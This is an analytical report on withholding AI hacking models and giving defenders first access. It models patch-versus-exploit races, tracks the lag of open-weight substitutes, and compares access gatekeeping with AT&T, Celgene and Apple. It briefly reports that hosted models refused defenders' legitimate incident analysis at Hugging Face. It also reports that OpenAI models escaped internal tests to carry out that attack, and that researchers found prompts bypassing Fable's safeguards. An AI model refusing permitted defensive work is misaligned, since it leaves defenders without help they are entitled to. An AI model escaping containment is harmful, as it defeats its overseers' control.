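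Each week, each side tries one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and all of them have it after about nine weeks, a figure the researchers took from industry data on how long repairs take. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software and use the differences to work out an exploit.

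The defender's extra steps drive the results. Landolt and colleagues assign each AI model a weekly chance of success at each step. Mythos Preview, for example, has a 31 per cent chance of finding a flaw and a 26 per cent chance of writing an exploit, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, has 22 and 14 per cent. The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out the attacker's shortcut through the patch, gives these averages:

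| Policy | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| New model for both sides | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| New model for the defender only | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Old model for both sides | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |

The defender comes first only when it has the better model. Withholding the new model from everyone slows both sides and leaves the attacker slightly ahead, so in this game it is a poor way to protect software.

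The full game includes both the attacker's shortcut and the gradual spread of patches. One unit of damage is a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. With two flaws, the defender's welfare is −13.22 when both sides have the new model and −9.47 when only the defender has it, so the defender's losses are about 28 per cent lower. The attack frequency also falls, from 0.34 to 0.26.

By contrast, when both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22, while attacks become more frequent. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where everyone runs to stay in place.

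Each week of withholding the model hurts the company, so it does not choose the longest possible window. In the two-flaw case, its best window is 24 weeks, which gives the defender 3.48 of the 3.75 points it could gain from having sole access to the new model. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks.

### What the 168 days depend on

These precise numbers are based on very uncertain inputs. Nobody has measured how often a given AI model writes a working exploit in a week, so Landolt and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts and estimate it from test results. They reran the game with 150 random variations of the estimates, and a defender-first window was still best in 80 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on which pair of models they compared. But they based the variations on how much the personas' estimates differed. Five personas of one model probably share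 its mistakes, so the variations are likely to cover too narrow a range.

The assumption about substitutes matters more. During the window, the attacker in the game has only the previous generation and cannot steal, copy or download anything better. Commey's formula includes the possibility that the attacker obtains a substitute, which can sharply reduce the value of a long window. If a good substitute appears after 100 days, most of the game's estimated benefit from the last 68 days disappears.

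The game also has only one defender, who gets the new model immediately. It leaves out defenders who would have to wait for access, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, so a longer window never makes anyone in the game less protected. Delay only costs the company money. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 units of damage per week. A lower cost makes the best window longer.

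This makes 168 days a poor guide for a real developer. Some companies earn more from a model while access to it is scarce, so delay might cost them almost nothing or even make them money. The game's optimal window would then be very long, for reasons unrelated to protecting software. Counting the losses of excluded defenders would probably shorten the window, although Landolt and colleagues did not test this.

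Some of the simplifications have the opposite effect. The attacker in the game cares only about doing damage, not about the expense, so attacks are more frequent than they would be in reality. On the other hand, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do.

The game may also understate the danger from patches. Its attacker can study a patch only after it has shipped, but open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. When a defender-first window produces hundreds of fixes, each one therefore also gives attackers a hint that they can use with a model anyone can download.

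I find the game persuasive as a reason to give defenders access first. Defenders need more steps than attackers, so giving both the same tool on the same day is likely to favour attackers across a wide range of assumed rates. The game is much less useful for deciding how many days the defenders' lead should last.

### How soon substitutes arrive

The best available evidence on substitutes comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, based on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from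 November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

AISI considered the network test weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations, and none included defenders fighting back. The researchers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek performed worse.

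In October, the research group Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, a lag at the upper end of AISI's range (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By the end of the year, an open-weight model had reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model whose weights became public in November with an Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models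 had broadly held.

Hacking ability seems to spread a little more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability for early 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a lag of 93 days for the leading open-weight model on December 3.

A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws in Z.ai's own tests but trailed both at developing exploits. If independent tests confirm this, GLM-5.3 is a stronger substitute for finding flaws, which defenders and attackers both need to do, than for developing exploits, which only attackers need to do. Z.ai first restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, so makers of substitutes can also give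 defenders access first.

Commey warns against treating the lag between release dates as the time an adversary has to wait. A state agency might steal a closed model months before an open-weight equivalent appears. An amateur might have to wait longer, because some open-weight models are very large. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3.

Even as a rough guide, the lag changes the earlier results. If sophisticated adversaries had to wait six months on average for a substitute, λS would be 2 instead of 0.95, and the six-month window would succeed 43 per cent of the time, down from 52. That figure allows for some adversaries getting a substitute early. If none could get one before an open-weight substitute appeared at exactly six months, the figure would be 63 per cent. A developer estimating how much time it has needs to know whether adversaries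 are more likely to gain access through theft or open publication.

The lag matters even more for opportunists. Commey estimates that release gives them nearly the whole capability, but this assumes they have almost no other way to get it, which stops being true once somebody publishes an equivalent. Withholding a hacking model in late 2026 therefore probably delays amateur misuse by about half a year rather than preventing it. The excluded defenders also get the equivalent on the same day as the attackers, which weakens the argument that restriction mainly holds defenders back. Commey's equations leave out events that supply everyone at once, because they treat each group's search as independent.

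In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Commey's account, the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The incident shows that defenders with a paid account can still be refused help when they need it, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

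Holding back AI hacking tools for a few months can be valuable, even though it can't keep them from malicious users for good. In June 2026 a commentary in Lawfare agreed with Western intelligence agencies that it was already too late to keep the tools from such users. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with the new model takes about 10 weeks to ship a patch for a single flaw, and users take another nine to finish installing it. Attackers can download an equivalent open-weight model after roughly 17 to 30 weeks, so defenders who start on the first day can just about protect software with one serious flaw in time. Those with hundreds of flaws, or who get access three months late, probably cannot. Extending the restriction after an equivalent model is available would keep the original from these defenders while doing little to keep the capability from attackers.

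## Who may decide on access, and who pays for being kept out?

A doctor eating in a restaurant may correctly suspect that the kitchen will make people ill. She can warn the other diners, but she can't close the restaurant. A health inspector who knows less than she does could close it, because the law gives inspectors that power and lets the owner appeal. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers could work out exactly how long a defender-first window should last and still have no authority to choose the defenders.

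*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to check an AI system from the authority to stop it. Outside evaluators can usually examine a model and warn about it, but the company that built it decides what to do. People disagree about whether that authority should stay with the company, pass to a government, or belong to nobody.

### Three claims to authority

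A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, because it has tested the model for months before outsiders know it exists, and it can act faster, changing a filter or closing an account within hours. Somebody also has to decide what to do when the model is finished, whether or not Congress has passed a law. But a developer can restrain only itself, and outsiders have to take its word for much of what it knows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes classification by developers as fast but lacking independent verification.

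A government can bind every company at once, has intelligence about foreign hackers that companies lack, and answers to voters. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. Toh and Jain would instead have independent evaluators decide which models need tighter access. They think legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. A government also answers only to its own voters, even though a model can harm or protect people anywhere.

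*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the case for open access. It argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, safe against every misuse, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to stop people using it directly and give them a narrow service instead. The few people who keep full access then gain power over everyone else, and a more capable model gives them more power. Howard expects people who want that power to try to steal the model or get jobs at the companies and agencies that guard it. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development open, so that many independent experts could look for threats and counter them.

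In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a more recent version of this view, Konwinski concedes that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". Konwinski wants a public research commons with enough computing power to work on frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that developers and governments should restrict a model only when the evidence makes them confident that it poses a serious risk, because otherwise businesses will have to rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

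Howard is right that gatekeepers gain power, but a developer that publishes weights also decides for everyone who might suffer from their misuse, and nobody can reverse that decision. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model for under $200, so developers can learn little about the copies people will use by testing the original. Howard's hope that many defenders will outmatch a few attackers is also doubtful in cybersecurity, where defenders must take more steps than attackers.

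### Depending on a kind gatekeeper

The philosopher Philip Pettit explained in *Republicanism* (1997) why a gatekeeper's power can be objectionable even if the gatekeeper behaves well. In his terms, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices without being answerable to them. An enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Pettit later gave the example of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which a banker indulges his wife, Nora, in almost everything. Law and custom still let him overrule her whenever he likes, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Unlike paternalism, domination requires only the power to override someone's choices.

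Under the rules of its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition limits Anthropic's power only formally, because Anthropic writes the policies and judges who has broken them. A security firm whose work depends on a restricted model therefore has a reason not to criticise Anthropic in public, even if Anthropic would never retaliate.

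Depending on a supplier is much less worrying if the customer can easily switch to another. A developer therefore has the most power over its users while its model has no substitute, and less once an equivalent open-weight model appears. A company can also defend withholding a new product by arguing that declining to sell it does not obviously interfere in anyone's life. That defence weakens once attackers have similar tools, because a hospital without them is then in more danger than before.

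Pettit argues that controlling power can prevent domination, even if the power isn't given away. A tax office interferes with everybody, but it doesn't dominate citizens who can vote, sue and see the rules. A developer could likewise keep its weights secret while publishing its criteria for access, explaining its refusals and letting an outsider hear appeals. Pettit applied the same standard to states, so moving the decision from a company to a ministry helps only if the ministry is accountable.

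### When one mistake is enough

Even honest and competent developers can make bad decisions as a group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for all of them.

Suppose five companies have similar models, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each company judges this correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases its model. Suppose instead that release would be beneficial and the companies are just as accurate. The table shows the chance of each kind of mistake under different rules.

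| Rule for release | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five developers can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| A developer and a government must both agree | 1% | 19% |

Real companies read the same test results and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes overlap. The chance that at least one of five such companies would make a harmful release therefore lies between 10 and 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position lean towards what the group would decide, for example by consulting the others or imagining a vote.

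The unilateralist's curse is a reason not to release a model that similar developers are holding back. It doesn't count against a developer that withholds a model while others release theirs, because the others remain free to release, though this also means that withholding may achieve little. When only one developer has a capability, as was apparently true of Anthropic in April 2026, its refusal to release the model works as a veto, and the main risk is that it wrongly blocks something beneficial. The developer can correct that mistake later by releasing the model, so it is less serious than wrongly publishing weights, but people who suffer attacks in the meantime are still harmed by the delay.

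None of this gives a lone developer the authority to decide who may use its model. A developer acts alone when it chooses which companies get access, as Anthropic did when it launched Project Glasswing, so the advice to consult others applies to that choice too.

### June 2026

In June 2026 the US government overruled one developer and persuaded another to delay. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which, according to S&P Global (2026), developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

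Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of defenders. Researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

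On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In his letter, Lutnick gave no specific reason but cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained in talks with Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that no other departments had formally reviewed it and that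 the law did not require them to.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. In its tests, three other models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, wrote the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

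On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The public model, Fable, stayed off until July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Defenders using Mythos had lost two weeks of a head start that lasts roughly 17 to 30 weeks, judging by how quickly open-weight models catch up.

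Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them more mildly, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who need them, and should not become the default. It also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying its tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress.

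On the public evidence, the order against Fable was hard to justify. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis. The government published no evidence, though it may have had some in secret.

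The government's motive remains unclear from the record. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic for alarming officials in April by telling them it had in effect built a cyber weapon. Sacks has a point, because a company that argues its technology is too dangerous for the public gives the government a reason to decide who gets access.

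The episode also weakens the claim that governments deserve this power because they answer to voters. Just Security pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, and that the law it probably used lets officials impose licence requirements privately. According to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had to write to Lutnick to ask what risk he saw. Congress questioned Kessler only after the restrictions had ended. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order. A voluntary scheme backed by that threat is close to the unchecked power that Pettit describes.

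Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would replace such letters with a legal requirement. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The department that sent the June letter would still make the final decision, but under rules that Congress had debated. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

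### Locked out during an attack

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how restricting access can hinder defenders. The company's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The first hosted models they tried blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

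Hugging Face's team used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to finish in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It had the staff and hardware to do this at short notice, but a small hospital probably wouldn't.

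Security executive Diana Kelley overstated the gap in access when she said, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no leading provider offered people responding to attacks a verified way around these blocks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* shows that its verification programme already relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for approved organisations. But the programme did not yet cover Fable or Mythos, and companies had to apply before they could use the relaxed versions.

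The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from internal tests. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Vetting customers does not protect against a model that the developer itself is running.

### Who qualifies

Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October 2026 to include Mythos. The three tiers now cover most kinds of security work, including the analysis that Hugging Face needed in July.

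| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
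| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand causes delays | None |

Anthropic sensibly asks for evidence that outsiders can check, but this favours established organisations. A company's own testing team needs proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a scheme that has run for a year and pays people to report flaws. A testing firm needs either a public credential in its own name, such as credit for a recently discovered flaw, or at least a year's registration, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. An excellent new firm could therefore wait a year for tools that its older competitors already have. Members of Project Glasswing move into the top tier, while new applicants must show they have work that they can't do in the tier below.

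Anthropic softens these rules. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, though this is not the same as an appeal to somebody independent.

Universities can apply, but none of the four kinds of applicant Anthropic describes for Red Team Access is an academic group studying how attacks work. Academics can also have trouble using ordinary AI models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not specify how long access lasted and seven did not report whether anyone used it. Lavinda had also won a 25-seat workspace for a research team and asked the university's IT department for permission to use it. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automatic ticket.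 This is one case, reported by the applicant, but it shows how a university can exclude its own researchers after a developer has granted them access.

Organisations outside the United States can also get access. When Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But when the US government began restoring access to Mythos 5 later that month, it started with US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners on June 30. Because the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, a European company that needs that tier to test a power grid depends partly on officials European voters cannot vote out.

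## How have other industries used safety to protect a market?

A company that screens customers for safety can use the same screening to exclude competitors. Courts and regulators dealt with this problem long before AI companies began vetting users, in cases involving telephones, prescription drugs, repairs and phone apps. The danger was at least partly real in each case. The records are unusually good because lawsuits and investigations opened the companies' files.

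### AT&T and foreign attachments

For decades, AT&T barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied to their telephone lines. It controlled American long-distance service and the local lines for more than 80 per cent of the country's telephones, and it could cut off anyone who disobeyed. The official reason was that a bad device could send electrical signals into the shared network and spoil other people's calls. Judge Oakes pointed out in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) that the ban also let AT&T keep its monopoly on telephone sets after Alexander Graham Bell's patents ran out.

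The first important challenge came from the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Customers had bought more than 125,000 of them since 1921. The company complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948. Seven years later, the FCC agreed that the cup did no physical harm to the network but upheld the ban because the cup could make the speaker's voice fainter and less clear.

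An appeals court reversed that decision. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, noted that the muffling affected only the two people on the call. AT&T accepted that customers could get privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice at least as much as the device did. Bazelon held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, he added that the procedure seemed unfair, since AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for permission.

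AT&T changed its rule as little as it could and went on to ban the Carterfone. The device held a telephone handset and connected it to a two-way radio, so that someone in the field could talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. According to the historian Peter Temin, the FCC official Bernard Strassburg insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the device would damage the network. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It said outside suppliers would divide that responsibility and resist any improvement that made their own products obsolete.

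The FCC rejected both arguments. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Commissioner Johnson (1968) faulted AT&T's rule for banning harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still keep out equipment that caused damage, and could set technical standards for the rest. But it could not excuse the ban by saying it hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless, because its rule had never depended on whether a device caused harm.

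AT&T then replaced the ban with a requirement that, from late 1968, customers connect rivals' equipment through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and charged for. The FCC let this rule take effect without approving it, and asked the National Academy of Sciences for technical advice.

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) confirmed that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, and AT&T later cited the study in support of its device. But the covering letter to the FCC said that a properly enforced programme of certifying equipment, installation and maintenance could protect the network just as well with or without the device. The panel included one manager from AT&T and another from its research arm, Bell Laboratories, so it was unlikely to be biased against the company.

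Some evidence supported AT&T. State regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded in 1973 that the equipment had made telephone service worse, according to History of Computer Communications. But their data came from AT&T, and the FCC was not persuaded. In 1975 it found that nobody had demonstrated harm from equipment that customers had long connected without the device, and it adopted certification instead. By 1978 the new rules also covered office switchboards.

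That was too late for Litton, which had sold office telephone systems until it left the market in 1974. It sued AT&T, and its best evidence came from AT&T's own files. In 1968 an AT&T task force, with orders to build "the strongest possible case to resist customer ownership of telephone equipment", described the protective device as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier". A 1972 report to management recommended dropping the requirement because AT&T could not produce evidence of harm to anyone. Two hotels in Atlanta had the same brand of switchboard, but only the hotel that bought it from the manufacturer, rather than leasing it from AT&T, needed a protective device.

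The jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith and awarded Litton $92.3 million, which the law tripled. AT&T had a reasonable reply to some of the charges, saying that it had feared an antitrust suit if it wrote and enforced standards for its rivals, and that several state regulators also preferred the device. Some of Litton's managers had bribed customers, and on appeal Oakes had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. Even so, AT&T's treatment of the Atlanta hotels is hard to explain. AT&T could say that it trusted its own maintenance and not the other hotel's, but certifying the maintenance workers would have solved that.

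### A dangerous drug and the samples nobody could buy

AT&T never showed much harm, but the drug company Celgene could easily do so. Thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects after doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness in the 1950s. Celgene brought it back in 1998 as Thalomid, a treatment for a complication of leprosy, and later sold a chemically similar drug, Revlimid, for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required Celgene to restrict the distribution of Revlimid. Under such safety programmes, a pharmacist may have to check that both doctor and patient have enrolled before dispensing the drug.

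The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, explained in *Federal Trade Commission's Brief as Amicus Curiae* how a programme like this can keep out competitors. To win approval for a generic drug, a manufacturer must test it against the original, using samples normally bought from a wholesaler. Wholesalers don't carry restricted drugs, so the manufacturer has to ask the brand company for samples, and the company can stop the competition by refusing to supply them. Congress foresaw this in 2007 and forbade companies to use safety programmes to "block or delay approval" of generics.

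In 2013 the generic manufacturer Mylan asked Celgene for samples of Revlimid. Celgene demanded nine categories of information about Mylan's safety arrangements. The FDA reviewed those arrangements and wrote to Celgene in May 2014 that they were acceptable and that it expected Celgene to supply the drug. Celgene still refused. By the FDA's count, 14 generic manufacturers had trouble getting enough Revlimid to test.

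In testimony to a House committee in 2020, quoted by 340B Report, Celgene's former chief executive, Mark Alles, denied that the company saw the programme as a way to delay generics. He said Celgene would sell samples to any manufacturer that accepted "our common-sense safety standards" and agreed to cover Celgene's legal risk. That is a fair starting position, because the tests put the drug into human volunteers and Celgene could have expected to share the blame if a baby had been harmed. The position is much weaker once the FDA has reviewed and approved the customer's precautions.

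The judge in Mylan's lawsuit seems to have agreed. According to Law360's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Celgene Corporation*, she indicated in 2017 that Celgene could probably be liable for what it did after Mylan's testing protocols received approval, but not for what it did before. She never had to rule on liability, because Celgene settled in July 2019 for $62 million.

The *Celgene Oversight Report* (2020), by the House committee's Democratic majority staff, quotes an internal Celgene presentation that listed "prevention of generic encroachment" among the benefits of a safety programme for Thalomid. The staff concluded that Celgene viewed its Revlimid programme as a business strategy and not as a safety programme. The presentation proves that people at Celgene knew the Thalomid programme would keep competitors out and counted this in its favour. They could also have wanted to prevent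 birth defects, so the presentation doesn't quite prove the staff's conclusion.

Celgene's use of patents is more damning. It had patented its method of restricting distribution, and in 2007 it sued Barr, another generic manufacturer, claiming that Barr's version of thalidomide infringed those patents. It also petitioned the FDA to refuse any generic thalidomide, arguing that two different safety programmes would confuse patients. If both had succeeded, a rival could not have copied Celgene's programme or run a different one. The FDA rejected the petition in 2014, after Barr had given up.

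Between Mylan's first request and the end of 2019, Celgene raised the price of Revlimid by 80 per cent. An economist hired by Mylan estimated that the lack of competition could have cost consumers up to $637 million. Both figures need careful reading because samples alone would not have opened the market in 2014. Celgene also held dozens of patents on the drug itself, and generic versions reached American patients only in 2022, under patent settlements that limited how much their manufacturers could sell.

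Since Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019, a generic manufacturer has been able to sue a brand company that refuses to sell it samples. For drugs with the strictest safety programmes, the manufacturer must first get an authorisation from the FDA, as the FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains. The Act also lets the FDA approve a separate safety programme for the generic version. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the agency had issued 60 authorisations and denied two. Manufacturers with poor precautions may not have applied, but the ratio suggests that safety was seldom a good reason to refuse a sample. Patients remained protected by a safety programme, but the FDA now decides whether a competitor is safe to supply, instead of the brand company.

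### Repairs

Many manufacturers limit who can repair their products by refusing to sell parts or locking the software that diagnoses faults. They say that untrained repairers will hurt themselves or their customers, and this does happen. In 2011 an iPhone began to smoke on an Australian airliner, and investigators found that an unauthorised repairer had left a loose screw inside, which punctured the battery.

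*Nixing the Fix*, the FTC's 2021 report to Congress, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for restricting repairs. Manufacturers could describe what might go wrong, but they had little data showing that independent shops did worse than authorised ones. The FDA had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about medical devices, where bad repairs can kill. It found too little evidence to conclude that there was a widespread problem with outside repairers, and it thought many of them did good work. The lack of data didn't prove that independent repairs were safe either, but the manufacturers were the ones asking to shut others out, and they earned money from every repair their customers could not get elsewhere.

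The leading court case on repairs concerns Kodak, which in the mid-1980s stopped selling copier parts to independent repair firms, many of which charged much less than Kodak did. Kodak said it wanted to protect the quality of service, so that customers would not blame its machines for somebody else's bad work. In 1992 the Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case, partly because that reason fitted the policy badly. Kodak was still selling parts to customers who repaired their own copiers, though they were not obviously more skilled than professional repairers.

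Kodak later argued that it had been protecting its patents, but in 1997 an appeals court treated this as a pretext. Only 65 of the thousands of parts Kodak had refused to sell were patented, and its parts manager had testified that patents "did not cross [his] mind" when the policy began. But in 2000 a different appeals court ruled for Xerox in a similar dispute. It saw no more reason to examine a patent owner's motives for refusing to sell than for suing to enforce the patent.

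Carmakers have made a claim closer to the ones about AI. Massachusetts voted in 2020 to give independent repair shops access to the data that new cars send wirelessly to their manufacturers. The carmakers sued, and in June 2023 the federal road safety agency supported them, warning that hackers could use open remote access to take control of moving cars. Two months later the agency accepted a compromise in which repairers would connect over a short-range link such as Bluetooth, so a hacker would have to be near the car. A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' suit in February 2025.

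### Apple and outside apps

Apple designed the iPhone so that people could install apps only from its own App Store, where its staff review each one. It says this keeps out malware and fraud. It also takes a commission of up to 30 per cent on many digital purchases.

The game company Epic sued Apple in 2020, and Apple's security argument largely succeeded. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that central review of apps made iPhones safer and that federal antitrust law allowed Apple to keep it. Apple's head of software also testified that Macs had far more malware because they have always run software from anywhere. But the judge noted that Apple had no comparable data for iPhones, and she thought he might be stretching the truth.

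She did order Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple complied by charging a 27 per cent commission on those outside purchases and showing customers a warning screen before they left the app. In 2025 she held Apple in contempt. The evidence included messages in which employees chose the wording of the warning, and one wrote that "'external website' sounds scary, so execs will love it."

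The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to allow outside apps and app stores. Under Article 6(4), a gatekeeper may still protect the integrity of its devices, but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that it has "duly justified". Under the Act's preamble, the gatekeeper must also show that no less restrictive measure would work. This puts the burden on the platform, whereas the Hush-A-Phone's maker had to wait years for a regulator to let it compete.

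Since March 2024 Apple has allowed other app stores on iPhones in Europe. It still checks every app for malware before anyone can install it. Regulators have mostly left that check alone but have objected to Apple's other restrictions. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for limiting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers, and said Apple had failed to show that the limits were necessary. Apple also introduced a fee per installation, which does nothing to stop malware. The Commission's preliminary view was that Apple was discouraging outside app stores with this fee, strict conditions for developers and a confusing installation process.

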